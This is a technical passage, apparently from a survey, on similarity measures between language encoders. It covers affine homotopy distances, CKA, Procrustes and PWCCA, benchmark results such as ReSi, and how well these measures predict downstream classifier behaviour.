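GULP's guarantee holds only on average over texts, so two encoders with a small GULP distance may still differ greatly on a few texts. In *On Affine Homotopy between Language Encoders*, Chan, Boumasmoud and colleagues look for a guarantee that holds for every text and applies to classifiers. They treat an encoder as a function on all possible strings, rather than a table of representations for a sample of strings, and ask how closely an affine transformation of one encoder can match the other.

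Two encoders are called homotopic here if some transformation of a chosen kind aligns them. This requires much less than the usual meaning of "homotopy", which is a continuous deformation of one function into another.

### The affine distance

An affine map *ψ* sends a vector *v* to *Av* + *b*. Chan and colleagues require the matrix *A* to be invertible and define the distance from an encoder *h* to an encoder *g* as

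$$d(h,g)=\inf_{\psi}\;\sup_{y}\;\|h(y)-\psi(g(y))\|$$

Here *g* is the source encoder and *h* is the target. For each map, the supremum is the largest error between the mapped source and the target over all texts *y*. The infimum (inf) is the smallest such error that any map can reach or approach.

The transformation applies only to the source encoder, because if both could be transformed, shrinking each almost to a point would make the distance between any two encoders zero. The distance is symmetric and obeys the triangle inequality if the maps may only rotate, reflect and shift, but it has neither property if all affine maps are allowed.

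Encoder A from the earlier example shows the asymmetry. Each text has a topic value of 5 or −5 and a sentiment value of 0.5 or −0.5, which gives four possible combinations. Let T be the projection of A that keeps the topic column and sets sentiment to 0.

We can map A onto T with an error as close to zero as we like by multiplying the sentiment column by a small enough number, so *d*(T, A) = 0. We can't map T onto A as closely, because T gives positive and negative football reports the same vector, while A's vectors for them are 1 apart. Any map must therefore miss at least one of them by at least 0.5. Leaving T unchanged achieves exactly that error, so *d*(A, T) = 0.5.

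### Ordering encoders

These zero distances define an order on encoders. An encoder *g* is at or above *h* if *d*(*h*, *g*) = 0, meaning that affine maps can reproduce *h* from *g*. If *g* is at or above *h* and *h* is at or above *k*, then *g* is at or above *k*. In the example, A is above T. A and C are each at or above the other because an invertible linear map connects them. A and B are not comparable because affine maps cannot reproduce the weak column of either one from the other, and the distance between them is 0.5 in both directions.

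An encoder's rank, the number of independent directions its vectors span, limits which encoders an affine map can produce from it. T has rank 1 and A has rank 2, and no affine map can add the direction that T lacks. Chan and colleagues state that if *d*(*h*, *g*) = 0, the rank of *h* is at most that of *g*, and that if the ranks are also equal, *h* is an affine transformation of *g*. They call two encoders exactly affinely homotopic when the distance is zero and the ranks match.

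The theorem needs a small correction because rank counts directions from the origin. Adding 1 to T's second column changes its vectors from (5, 0) and (−5, 0) to (5, 1) and (−5, 1). This raises the rank from 1 to 2, although the two encoders differ only by a shift and the distance between them is zero. Subtracting the mean vector before computing the rank fixes this.

### The bound for one classifier

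Suppose someone has trained a linear classifier on *h*, with weights *E* and offsets *b*, and an affine map *ψ*(*v*) = *Av* + *c* reproduces *h* from *g* to within *ε* on every text. Feeding the mapped vectors into the same classifier gives

$$\operatorname{softmax}\big(E(A\,g(y)+c)+b\big)$$

This is a linear classifier on *g*, with weights *EA* and offsets *Ec* + *b*. Before the softmax, its scores differ from those of the original classifier by *E*(*h*(*y*) − *ψ*(*g*(*y*))). Multiplying by *E* can lengthen a vector by a factor of at most ‖*E*‖, the norm of the weights, so the scores differ by at most ‖*E*‖*ε*. The softmax then multiplies differences by at most a constant *κ*, which is 1/2 for the ordinary softmax and Euclidean distances. Taking better and better maps gives

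$$\inf_{E',\,b'}\;\sup_y\;\big\|\operatorname{softmax}(E\,h(y)+b)-\operatorname{softmax}(E'g(y)+b')\big\|\;\le\;\kappa\,\|E\|\,d(h,g)$$

There is a linear classifier on *g* whose predictions differ from those of the given classifier on *h* by at most the right-hand side on every text.

The bound can be quite tight. For example, a sentiment classifier on A whose two labels give the sentiment column weights of 1 and −1 assigns a probability of 73% to the correct label. A classifier on T must treat positive and negative football reports alike, so the best it can do is assign 50% to each label. The two probability vectors, (0.73, 0.27) and (0.5, 0.5), are 0.33 apart, and the bound is 0.35.

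With weights ten times as large, the classifier on A assigns nearly all the probability to one label for each input. The gap grows to 0.71 and the bound to 3.5. That bound is useless because two probability vectors can never be more than 1.41 apart.

The bound also works in only one direction. Since *d*(T, A) = 0, A can reproduce every linear classifier on T, but T can't reproduce some of A's sentiment classifiers. Showing that two encoders perform similarly therefore requires a small distance in both directions. Almudévar and Ortega reach the same conclusion about stitching, which feeds one model's representation through a small trained connector into another model's later layers, so they compute a score in each direction and keep the lower one.

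### All classifiers at once

Chan and colleagues want a guarantee for any downstream task, so they also state a bound on the worst case over all linear classifiers. Their Theorem 5.1 says that this worst gap is at most

$$\kappa\;\sup_{\varphi}\;d(\varphi\circ h,\;g)$$

where *φ* ranges over all invertible affine maps. The proof splits each classifier into a part with norm 1 and an affine map *φ* that absorbs the size of the weights, and then takes the worst *φ*.

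Because *φ* can be arbitrarily large, the right-hand side is always either zero or infinite. Multiplying the target by *t* also multiplies the best map by *t*, so the distance grows by the same factor. If *d*(*h*, *g*) is above zero, increasing *t* therefore pushes the supremum to infinity. If *d*(*h*, *g*) is zero, it stays zero for every *φ*. The theorem is true, but it gives no information about encoders that match only approximately.

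A better proof wouldn't help, because two encoders can be as close as we like and still differ completely on some task. If we shrink A's sentiment column to ±0.001, for example, A's distance from T falls to 0.001. A classifier that puts a weight of 10,000 on that column still predicts the sentiment with probability close to 1, while the best imitation on T still gives 50%.

The claim about every task therefore holds only for exact matches, where *d*(*h*, *g*) = 0 and *g* supports an equivalent of every linear classifier on *h*. For approximate matches, the bound for one classifier applies to all classifiers whose weights have norm at most *M*, so none of their predictions differ between *h* and *g* by more than *κMd*(*h*, *g*). This covers infinitely many tasks, but not those that need large weights to use a faint direction. GULP's penalty on large weights serves a similar purpose to the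 limit *M*.

### Measuring the distance on real encoders

Since nobody can search all strings for the worst error, Chan and colleagues used the training texts of six GLUE tasks (SST-2, MRPC, RTE, CoLA, MNLI and QQP), keeping only the first 10,000 examples of the last two. They compared the 25 MultiBERTs with each other and with ELECTRA and RoBERTa, two BERT-like models that also produce 768-dimensional vectors. For each ordered pair of encoders, they fitted an affine map by gradient descent and recorded the largest error on any text. When comparing layers, they minimised the mean squared error, which made the optimisation more stable, and then recorded the largest error.

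These shortcuts bias the result in opposite directions. A sample may miss the hardest texts, which lowers the measured distance, while an imperfectly optimised map raises it. Fitting the map and measuring its error on the same texts also makes the encoders look more similar than they are when there are few texts. A least-squares map between two unrelated random encoders with 768 columns would explain about 31% of the target's variance on RTE's 2,500 texts, but about 1% on SST-2's 67,000.

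The distances depended mainly on the target encoder. Some encoders were easy to map onto from almost any source, and others were hard. In the early layers, the same encoders were easy targets on every task, but in later layers the easy targets varied by task.

Encoder rank is one possible explanation, since the map has more to reproduce when the target has more independent directions. Exact rank is hard to compute numerically, so Chan and colleagues counted the singular values above a small threshold. The rank correlation between this count and the median distance *to* an encoder was 0.312 on RTE, 0.609 on MRPC and 0.389 on QQP. They found no significant correlation between the count and the median distance *from* an encoder.

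This evidence is fairly weak. The paper describes all three correlations as significant at the 5% level, but with one data point for each of 27 encoders, a correlation of 0.312 would have a p-value of about 0.11. The paper also cautions that the results may depend on the threshold. An earlier version reported correlations of 0.560 for MRPC and 0.427 for SST-2, but the final list of significant results omits SST-2.

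Chan and colleagues then tested rank directly by removing the weakest components of each MultiBERT, which cut it to between 20% and 90% of its full rank. Rank affected how well the encoders mapped onto each other, but the distances were mostly symmetric, with no clear difference between mapping to a low-rank encoder and mapping from one. This may be partly because the removed components were small, so failing to reproduce them added little to the error. They conclude that rank only partly explains the asymmetry, and suggest that some encoders may be approximately linear combinations of others, which would make them easy to map to but not from.

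Rank has a clearer effect in simpler networks. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) studies deep linear networks, which have several layers with no nonlinear step between them. Some process only the input directions that the task requires, while others also process irrelevant ones and so have higher-rank representations. Linear regression predicted the low-rank representations well from the high-rank ones, but did worst when predicting high-rank from low-rank.

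### Could scale explain the asymmetry?

The distance is measured in the target's units, so doubling the length of the target's vectors doubles every distance to it, while doubling the source's vectors changes nothing. If all 27 encoders were equally related and differed only in the size of their vectors, those with large vectors would be hard targets from every source, which is the pattern Chan and colleagues observed. In describing the experiment, they do not mention rescaling the vectors before fitting the maps.

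Encoders differ in scale. *Exact Permutation Recovery Under Unknown Scalar Affine Transformation* (2026) matched English sentences with their translations, using a different sentence encoder for each side, and found that the two encoders' centred vectors differed in scale by a factor of about 3. The MultiBERTs share a design and a training recipe, so their scales may be closer. We don't know whether scale produced any of the observed asymmetry, but it would be easy to check.

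Dividing each distance by the radius of the smallest ball that contains all the target's vectors would help test whether overall scale explains why some targets are harder than others. Shrinking the source almost to a point at the ball's centre brings the error down to this radius, so the ratio always lies between 0 and 1. If some targets were still harder after the division, scale couldn't be the whole explanation. Almudévar and Ortega similarly divide their directed reconstruction score by the target's variance.

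Neither correction deals with stretching. The distance from A to T is 0.5, but the distance from C to T is 5 because C's sentiment column is ten times as large. A and C have the same radius, about 5.02, so dividing the distances by the radius gives 0.10 and 0.995, even though A and C support the same linear classifiers. The distances also violate the triangle inequality, since the distance from C to A is 0 and the two steps from C to A to T add up to 0.5, less than the direct distance of 5.

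### Do the distances predict behaviour?

To test the link with behaviour, Chan and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the target's last layer for each task. They then searched for the classifier on the source whose probabilities were closest to the target classifier's, and recorded the largest gap on any text. To roughly approximate the worst case over all tasks, they repeated this with 100 classifiers fitted to random labels and kept the largest gap. The 25 MultiBERTs give 600 ordered pairs.

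The table shows how strongly each intrinsic measure correlates with these gaps. Each cell gives Pearson's correlation, then Spearman's rank correlation.

| Task and labels | Affine distance | Procrustes | CCA (mean squared) | PWCCA | Linear CKA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, real | 0.545 / 0.080 | 0.937 / 0.095 | 0.932 / 0.172 | 0.970 / 0.016 | 0.231 / 0.088 |
| SST-2, random | 0.723 / 0.621 | 0.539 / 0.157 | 0.457 / 0.071 | 0.566 / 0.231 | 0.320 / 0.295 |
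| MRPC, real | 0.707 / 0.309 | 0.697 / 0.250 | 0.733 / −0.001 | 0.743 / 0.220 | 0.241 / 0.214 |
| MRPC, random | 0.790 / 0.231 | 0.755 / 0.025 | 0.879 / 0.178 | 0.875 / 0.059 | 0.174 / 0.030 |
| RTE, real | 0.570 / 0.534 | 0.401 / 0.053 | 0.429 / 0.037 | 0.250 / 0.308 | 0.078 / 0.185 |
| RTE, random | 0.718 / 0.234 | 0.870 / 0.317 | 0.778 / −0.147 | 0.780 / 0.338 | 0.205 / 0.240 |
| CoLA, real | 0.204 / 0.196 | 0.529 / 0.006 | 0.553 / 0.040 | 0.550 / 0.185 | 0.215 / 0.165 |
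| CoLA, random | 0.429 / 0.348 | 0.664 / 0.078 | 0.318 / 0.133 | 0.786 / 0.340 | 0.513 / 0.380 |

The published table contains some errors. Its first SST-2 row is labelled as the affine distance, but the earlier version labels that row as the trained classifier and has nearly the same figures for the other four measures. Some of the significance marks are also wrong. A correlation of 0.025 is marked as significant at the 1% level, but one of 0.870 is not. The threshold for 600 independent pairs is about 0.105, though these pairs aren't independent because each encoder appears in 48 of them.

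On SST-2 with real labels, three measures have Pearson correlations above 0.93, but no rank correlation reaches 0.2. Pearson's correlation measures how closely the points follow a straight line, and a few distant points can dominate it, while rank correlation uses only the order of the points. Suppose one of the 25 encoders is an unusual target, so that its 24 pairs lie 20 standard deviations from the rest on both the intrinsic and the extrinsic measure. Even if the two measures are unrelated across the other 576 pairs, Pearson's correlation is 0.94 and the rank correlation is 0.12.

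The correlations alone can't show whether this happened, but the figures for Procrustes distance (0.937 and 0.095) are very close to those in this example. Differences in overall scale can't be the cause, because CCA ignores scale and still reaches 0.932. If the explanation is right, an intrinsic measure can identify an encoder that is unlike all the others but is little help in deciding which of two ordinary encoders is the better substitute.

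How CKA compares with the other measures also depends on which correlation is used. Chan and colleagues conclude that CKA reflects behaviour less faithfully than measures that align the encoders, and it has the lowest Pearson correlation in six of the eight rows. By rank correlation, though, it does better than CCA in six rows and better than Procrustes distance in five. Other tests of CKA have also produced conflicting results.

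The affine distance has the highest rank correlation with the behavioural gap in five rows, which is the best evidence in its favour. Some of that correlation may come from the method, since both quantities depend on the single worst text and are computed by gradient descent. The behavioural gap is also measured in predicted probabilities, so these results don't show whether the distance predicts differences in accuracy.

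Chan and colleagues acknowledge that real encoders may be related in nonlinear ways that an affine map misses, and that their guarantees cover linear classifiers but not fine-tuning of the whole encoder. They also note that approximating the worst case over classifiers can take up to 72 hours on 32 processor cores for a large dataset such as SST-2.

### Later work on affine maps

Affine maps were first chosen because people often put a linear classifier on top of an encoder. Lee and Kondor (2026) give a theoretical reason in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*. They consider two models that compute their output scores linearly from final-layer vectors of the same width *D*. If the models give identical scores on every input, the vectors span all *D* directions, and both output matrices have rank *D*, then an invertible linear map connects the two sets of vectors. Allowing offsets in the output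 layer makes the map affine. They also prove a version for models whose scores agree approximately, with an error that depends on how evenly the output matrix scales different directions.

The rank condition is reasonable for a language model that scores tens of thousands of tokens. It fails for a sentiment classifier on a 768-column encoder, because two labels constrain at most two directions. Two such classifiers can agree perfectly while their encoders differ in all the other directions.

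Gorbett and Jana (2026) tested affine maps between newer encoders from companies such as OpenAI, Google and Cohere in *Ventriloquist LLMs*. They trained a linear classifier on the target encoder's vectors, fitted an affine map from the source encoder to the target on the same training texts, and ran the unchanged classifier on mapped vectors for new texts. Across four encoder pairs, accuracy fell by 0.6 to 2.7 percentage points on SST-2. It fell by at most 0.3 points on DBpedia, another text classification dataset. The largest drop was on the TREC dataset, from 97.0% to 91.2%, when they mapped Google's Gemini encoder onto Cohere's. An affine map therefore preserves most of the information these classifiers use, even between encoders from different companies.

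They also mapped the final vectors of one chatbot-style model into the output layer of another and asked the combined model 100 multiple-choice questions from the MMLU exam. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Weaker model (own score) | Stronger model (own score) | Weaker model's vectors, stronger model's output layer | Stronger model's vectors, weaker model's output layer |
|---|---|---|---|
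| Llama3-8B (58) | Qwen2.5-7B (70) | 48 | 68 |
| Gemma3-270M (22) | Llama3-8B (58) | 20 | 49 |
| Gemma3-270M (22) | Qwen2.5-7B (70) | 21 | 68 |
| Llama3.2-1B (42) | Llama3-8B (58) | 36 | 58 |
| Llama3.2-1B (42) | Qwen2.5-7B (70) | 28 | 69 |

With 100 questions, each score has a standard error of up to 5 points, but the scores clearly depend mainly on the source, whereas the distances in the MultiBERT experiments depended mainly on the target. These findings are compatible because accuracy measures whether the mapped vectors still contain the answer, while the affine distance measures the worst error in the target's units. The contrast is consistent with scale having shaped the MultiBERT distances, but the experiments differ in too many other ways to confirm this.

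A directional measure can avoid the problem of scale by using only nearest neighbours. *The Wittgensteinian Representation Hypothesis* (2026) examines one such measure, Cycle-kNN. For each text, it finds the nearest neighbours under one encoder, then finds those neighbours' own nearest neighbours under the other encoder, and checks whether the original text is among them. The score is the share of texts that pass this check, and it stays the same if either encoder's vectors are multiplied by a constant. Swapping the encoders can change the score. The difference between the two directions mainly reflects which encoder has the tighter neighbourhoods, so it doesn't show whether one encoder can reproduce the other.

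Gorbett and Jana also tried affine maps at different depths. The maps failed almost entirely in the early and middle layers and worked only in the last one or two. Gorbett and Jana therefore attribute the match to similar output spaces, not to shared reasoning inside the models.

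## Checking similarity measures against downstream behaviour

The correlations reported for the affine distance came from a test that works for any similarity measure. A researcher collects encoders that differ in some behaviour, computes how dissimilar each pair is in representation and in behaviour, and reports the rank correlation between the two. The correlation is close to 1 if the pairs with the least similar representations also behave least alike, and close to 0 if the measure is unrelated to the behaviour.

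Ding and colleagues instead take the most accurate encoder as a reference and compare every other encoder only with that one. A weak encoder would make a worse reference, because it may be far from the strong encoders and even further from other weak ones that make different mistakes. The encoders also need to differ in behaviour, since otherwise there are no differences for a similarity measure to predict.

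### Different seeds and deleted components

Before the full test, Ding and colleagues made two simpler checks on BERT-Base. The first compared every layer of one model with every layer of the same model and of another pretrained from a different seed, averaging over five pairs of models. Under PWCCA, layer 7 was further from the other model's layer 7 than from any other layer of its own model. CKA did better, placing the other model's layer 7 closer than layers 4 and 10 of the same model. Procrustes distance fell between the two and distinguished layers once they were four or five apart.

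For the second check, they deleted principal components from BERT's last layer, starting with the lowest-variance ones, and tracked the accuracy of a linear sentiment probe. They counted a change as detectable once the distance between the full and reduced representations exceeded the usual distance between representations from two different seeds. The probe's accuracy was 80% before any deletions, and guessing gives 50%.

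| Measure | Share of components deleted before the change is detectable | Probe accuracy at that point |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes | about 85% | 70% |
| CKA | 97% | 63% |

By the time CKA registers a change, only about 23 of the 768 components are left and the probe has lost more than half of its advantage over guessing. The way each measure weights variance explains much of this. If the components have variances *λᵢ* and only the strongest *k* survive, the CKA between the full and the reduced representation, and the cosine of the Procrustes angle *θ* between them, are

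$$\text{CKA}=\sqrt{\frac{\sum_{i\le k}\lambda_i^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}},\qquad \cos\theta=\sqrt{\frac{\sum_{i\le k}\lambda_i}{\sum_i\lambda_i}}$$

If the *i*-th component's variance is proportional to 1/*i*, keeping 23 of 768 components discards almost half of the total variance. The Procrustes cosine then falls to 0.72, but CKA is still 0.99.

### Four benchmarks on BERT

Ding and colleagues then ran the full test on four collections of encoders. The table gives Spearman's rank correlation between each measure's distances and the differences in accuracy.

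| What varies | Behaviour | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer and pretraining seed (10 BERT-Base models, 12 layers each) | Probe on QNLI | 0.862 | 0.876 | 0.763 |
| Same | Probe on SST-2 | 0.890 | 0.905 | 0.829 |
| Deleted components and pretraining seed (10 models, 14 levels of deletion) | Probe on SST-2 | 0.860 | 0.751 | 0.870 |
| Fine-tuning seed (the 100 BERTs of McCoy and colleagues) | HANS, where word overlap misleads | 0.551 | 0.462 | 0.568 |
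| Pretraining and fine-tuning seed (100 smaller BERTs) | Stress test on antonyms | 0.243 | 0.227 | 0.204 |
| Same | Stress test on numbers | 0.071 | 0.122 | 0.031 |

The high correlations in the first two rows are weaker evidence for the similarity measures than they seem. Probe accuracy depends strongly on the layer and only weakly on the seed, so counting the layers between two representations would probably give a high correlation too.

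The HANS row shows that the distances partly predict which models will fail on HANS, even though they come from the models' vectors for ordinary MNLI sentences, on which all 100 models perform almost equally well. Kendall's rank correlation is 0.41 for PWCCA, which means that for two models picked at random, PWCCA correctly identifies the one whose HANS accuracy is further from the best model's about 71% of the time. The figure for CKA is 66%, and guessing would give 50%. The differences between the three measures were statistically significant at most layers.

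No measure did well on the stress tests. Ding and colleagues suggest that this may be because accuracy varied less there than on HANS, where it ranged from 0 to nearly 60%, and because two sources of randomness may be harder to handle than one. Results were similar for image networks, where correlations with probe accuracy were between 0.36 and 0.51 but correlations with accuracy on corrupted images were only about 0.05.

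Procrustes distance has the best average over the six rows, at 0.58, against 0.56 for CKA and 0.54 for PWCCA. It ranks first only on the antonym test but never below second.

### The six tests in ReSi

*ReSi*, the benchmark of 24 measures introduced earlier, covers more kinds of difference. Its language models are BERT, ALBERT (a BERT variant whose layers share weights) and SmolLM2-1.7B, a small autoregressive model. The BERT runs start from different MultiBERTs. *ReSi* fine-tunes all the models on SST-2 or MNLI, and five of its six tests use only the last layer.

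Two of the tests compare models that differ only in random seed. One correlates dissimilarity with the difference in accuracy, and the other with the difference in output. *ReSi* measures output difference by the share of texts that get different labels and by the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart the predicted probabilities are.

Three more tests use groups of five models each and check whether models from the same group look more alike than models from different groups:

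- In the label test, the groups had different shares of their training labels replaced with random ones, which a model can only memorise.
- In the shortcut test, an extra token in front of each training sentence gave away the correct label with a reliability that differed between groups.
- In the augmentation test, the groups trained on text with different amounts of random word swaps, deletions and synonyms.

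The last test checks whether similarity falls steadily with the number of layers between two representations of the same model.

The results below are for BERT on SST-2 and use the divergence to measure output difference. The group tests use a score that is 1 if every same-group pair ranks above every pair from different groups. A random ranking would score about 0.29 with three groups and 0.44 with two.

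| Measure | Accuracy difference | Output difference | Labels | Shortcut | Augmentation | Layer order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CKA | −0.06 | 0.48 | 0.59 | 0.38 | 0.61 | 0.96 |
| Distance correlation | −0.10 | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.39 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Procrustes | −0.14 | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.99 |
| Rank similarity | 0.14 | 0.56 | 0.34 | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.96 |
| PWCCA | −0.33 | −0.32 | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.35 | 1.00 |
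| GULP (no penalty) | −0.36 | −0.30 | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.45 |
| Random ranking | 0 | 0 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0 |

Distance correlation applies CKA's formula to centred tables of distances instead of dot products. Rank similarity is a form of neighbour overlap that also accounts for the order of the shared neighbours.

CKA ranks first for language when *ReSi* combines all tests, datasets and models, but only eighth for images and eleventh for graphs. Even for language, CKA does only slightly better than random ranking on the shortcut test above, while rank similarity does much better.

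Hardly any measure predicts differences in accuracy between these BERTs, possibly because the differences are mostly due to chance. Sellam and colleagues found that classifiers built on different MultiBERTs disagree on 4.4% of SST-2 examples, or about 38 of the 872 sentences in the validation set. SST-2 has two labels, so whenever two classifiers disagree, exactly one is right. If each is equally likely to be right, chance alone produces accuracy gaps of about 0.7 percentage points. Accuracy gaps on SST-2 are more predictable for the other two models, with CKA reaching 0.66 for ALBERT and 0.48 for SmolLM2.

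Rank similarity's lead on output difference doesn't carry over to other models or to MNLI either:

| Measure | BERT, MNLI | ALBERT, MNLI | SmolLM2, MNLI | BERT, SST-2 | ALBERT, SST-2 | SmolLM2, SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.08 | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.52 |
| Distance correlation | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.13 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Procrustes | 0.26 | −0.08 | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
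| Aligned cosine | 0.37 | 0.09 | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.77 | 0.39 |
| Rank similarity | 0.08 | −0.06 | 0.08 | 0.56 | 0.26 | 0.15 |
| GULP (no penalty) | 0.35 | −0.10 | 0.25 | −0.30 | 0.25 | no value |

Aligned cosine rotates one encoder's vectors onto the other's, as Procrustes distance does, and then averages the cosine similarity between each text's two vectors. It has the highest average in this table, although *ReSi* recommends distance correlation to people who care most about differences in output.

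### The effect of preprocessing

*ReSi* includes two versions of Procrustes distance that differ only in preprocessing. Both centre the columns, but only one then scales each table to norm 1. On SST-2, leaving out the scaling raises the score on the label test from 0.49 to 0.86 for BERT, and the correlation with output difference from 0.40 to 0.76 for ALBERT. The overall size of the vectors evidently differs between these models in a way related to their behaviour, and scaling removes that information.

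Scaling can also help. Without it, the correlation with output difference falls from 0.26 to 0.07 for BERT on MNLI, and the correlation in one of the graph tests falls from 0.63 to −0.18.

Pooling also affects the results. When *ReSi* averages BERT's token vectors instead of taking the first one, CKA's correlation with output difference on MNLI rises from 0.30 to 0.45, while aligned cosine's falls from 0.37 to zero. GULP's score for layer order on SST-2 rises from 0.45 to 0.98. These changes are larger than most gaps between competing measures, so a ranking of measures applies only to the way the vectors were prepared.

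### Why CKA leads in some tests and trails in others

PWCCA puts the layers of a single BERT in perfect order in *ReSi* but does poorly when Ding and colleagues compare layers across models with different seeds. In the comparison across seeds, a good measure has to match layer 7 in one model to layer 7 in another. CKA does this well because the strongest components dominate its score, and these tend to be similar across seeds. PWCCA gives more weight to weak components, which vary more between seeds. Layers of the same model share many of these weak components, which would explain why PWCCA does better in *ReSi*.

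The deletion benchmark removes only components that have almost no effect on CKA. A probe on a frozen encoder can still use these components, so removing them lowers its accuracy while CKA barely changes.

The output of a two-label classifier depends on a single direction in the encoder's space, the difference between the classifier's two rows of weights. If fine-tuning has made that direction one of those with the highest variance, as the earlier evidence on high-variance columns suggests, CKA gives it a large weight, while mean squared CCA would give it only 1/768. This probably helps CKA predict output differences on SST-2, the task the models were trained on.

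The HANS models are also fine-tuned, but PWCCA does better than CKA on them. HANS requires syntactic knowledge that ordinary MNLI sentences rarely test, and this information may lie in weaker components. All 100 models come from the same pretrained BERT, so their weak components start out identical and any differences come from fine-tuning. When Ding and colleagues varied the pretraining seed as well, PWCCA did worst on both stress tests. Neither study tested this explanation directly, but it fits the results.

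Ding and colleagues compare accuracies, while *ReSi*'s output difference also captures disagreement between equally accurate classifiers. Each row of Ding's table tests a single behaviour, but a similarity score summarises all the differences between two encoders, so Ding and colleagues expect correlations well below 1 even for a good measure. They look for a measure that does reasonably well on many behaviours.

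### Why GULP's guarantee did not help

GULP has a guarantee about linear probes, but in *ReSi* its correlation with output difference is −0.30 for BERT on SST-2. The guarantee can be true without being useful here, for several reasons.

GULP's formula gives only an upper bound, so a value above 1 guarantees nothing. *ReSi* ran GULP without a penalty. In that case, its square is 2*k*(1 − *R*²_CCA) for two encoders with *k* columns, where *R*²_CCA is the mean squared canonical correlation. With 768 columns, GULP is below 1 only if *R*²_CCA is above 0.9993. Two BERTs trained from different seeds are unlikely to come close to that.

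SST-2 also had too few texts. After centring, its 872 validation sentences allow at most 871 independent patterns. If two encoders each span 768 of them, they must have at least 665 in common, so at least 665 of the 768 canonical correlations are exactly 1 whatever the encoders have learned. The problem disappears on MNLI, whose validation set has 9,815 examples. For BERT, GULP's correlation with output difference rises to 0.35 on MNLI, slightly above CKA's 0.30, and PWCCA's rises from −0.32 to 0.22. *ReSi* has no GULP value on SST-2 for SmolLM2, whose vectors have 2,048 numbers.

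The shortage of texts explains why GULP would be uninformative on SST-2, but not why its correlation is negative. *ReSi* also trains its classifiers together with the encoder, whereas GULP's guarantee is for ridge regressions on frozen vectors.

None of this shows how GULP would perform with a positive penalty. A penalty of zero gives all components equal weight, which Boix-Adserà and colleagues argue harms a measure. In their experiments on image networks, GULP correlated strongly with Procrustes distance at some positive penalties. A fairer test would use the same penalty as the probes.

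### Larger language models

Newer studies have moved from BERT to large language models, but few test similarity against behaviour. In *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, Wu and Khosla (2026) compared 16 models, including BERT-like encoders and recent Llama, Qwen and Mistral models. They ranked the distances between all pairs of texts in each model, then correlated those ranks using only pairs in which one text is among the other's nearest neighbours in at least one of the models. The average correlation on web text was about 0.53 with all pairs included, 0.31 with neighbourhoods of 20% of the texts, and 0.10 with neighbourhoods of 0.5%.

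Some of this drop may come from the selection, because a pair that qualifies by being close in one model can be far apart in the other, and such pairs lower the correlation. The result is still a reason for caution when comparing encoders for search, where only the nearest texts matter. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2024) therefore compares encoders for retrieval both by linear CKA on their vectors and by how similar their search results are for the same queries.

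The choice of texts affects agreement too. Wu and Khosla made groups of sentences that share a property and measured agreement within each group. Agreement was 0.50 among paraphrases, 0.48 for a mixed set of sentences, and 0.33 among sentences with the same syntactic form but different words. When they altered the sentences given to one of the two models, changes in logical scope reduced agreement more than changes in syntax or in who did what to whom. A score on general web text mostly reflects topics and can hide such differences.

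*What if I ask in alia lingua?* (2025) does compare vector similarity with behaviour, but across languages within one model rather than across models. It measures how consistently a model answers multiple-choice questions in two languages, taking into account whether it makes the same mistakes. It also computes the cosine similarity between the model's vectors for translated sentences, minus a baseline computed from mismatched sentences. In Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, pairs of languages with more consistent answers also tended to have more similar vectors. The experiment covers only some of the layers and doesn't show that the similar vectors cause the consistent answers.

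### When models work together

*Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction*, from June 2026, examines a different kind of behaviour, which is how well two models cooperate. Its 23 open-weight models have between 1 and 72 billion parameters and form 276 pairs, including each model with a copy of itself. The main similarity score is the average linear CKA over all pairs of layers. It ranges from 0.106 for two Gemma models to 0.92 for phi-4 paired with itself. (A model's score with itself is below 1 because the average includes mismatched layers.)

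The pairs played four games. In one, a model gave a one-word hint and its partner had to guess the secret word. In the other three, the models contributed to a shared pot that grew by 30% each round, divided a dollar without their combined requests exceeding it, or tried to guess two thirds of the average of both players' numbers.

Each model appears in many pairs, and a model that is good at guessing words will raise the results of all of them. The study therefore estimates

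$$Y_{ij}=\alpha+\beta\,\text{CKA}_{ij}+u_i+v_j+\varepsilon_{ij}$$

where *Yᵢⱼ* is the result for models *i* and *j*, the terms *uᵢ* and *vⱼ* absorb what is peculiar to each model, and *β* is the effect of similarity. With CKA computed on WikiText, the least similar and the most similar pairs differed by 66% in correct guesses. Per unit of CKA, earnings rose by 35% in the shared-pot game and 30% in the dollar game, but scores in the number game rose by only 4.5%. Three other sets of texts gave the same direction, as did versions of CKA that correct for small samples.

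Pairs of similar models were also less original. In four writing tasks, both models brainstormed, and then each wrote its own text from the combined ideas. Pairs with higher CKA produced fewer distinct texts in ten attempts, most clearly for haiku. Text quality showed no trend with CKA.

The effects remained after the researchers controlled for differences in general ability. They also remained in a separate analysis that controlled for whether the models were identical, came from the same family, used the same tokenizer or differed in size. In that analysis, CKA was the strongest of the five predictors of cooperation, but its coefficient was only 0.060. The paper describes the results as standardised and CKA as rescaled to run from 0 to 1, so the least and most similar pairs would differ in cooperation by 6% of a standard deviation.

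In the number game, similarity no longer had a significant effect once the analysis included how far apart the models' choices were. The first third of the layers predicted both cooperation and originality best, so the last layer, which most of *ReSi*'s tests use, may not be the right one for every behaviour. The study is also observational. Models with overlapping training data, for example, might both have similar vectors and understand each other's hints more easily, and nobody could measure that overlap directly.

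### Validating a measure for a particular use

Because the results depend so much on the setting, anyone who plans to rely on a similarity score should test it on their own encoders and tasks. The main statistical difficulty is that pairs of encoders aren't independent when they share an encoder.

An extreme case shows how much this matters. Suppose encoder *i* has a number *aᵢ* for how unusual its vectors are and a number *cᵢ* for how unusual its behaviour is. The distance between two encoders is *aᵢ* + *aⱼ*, and their behavioural difference is *cᵢ* + *cⱼ*. If both sets of numbers have mean zero, then for *n* encoders

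$$\sum_{i<j}(a_i+a_j)(c_i+c_j)=(n-2)\sum_i a_ic_i$$

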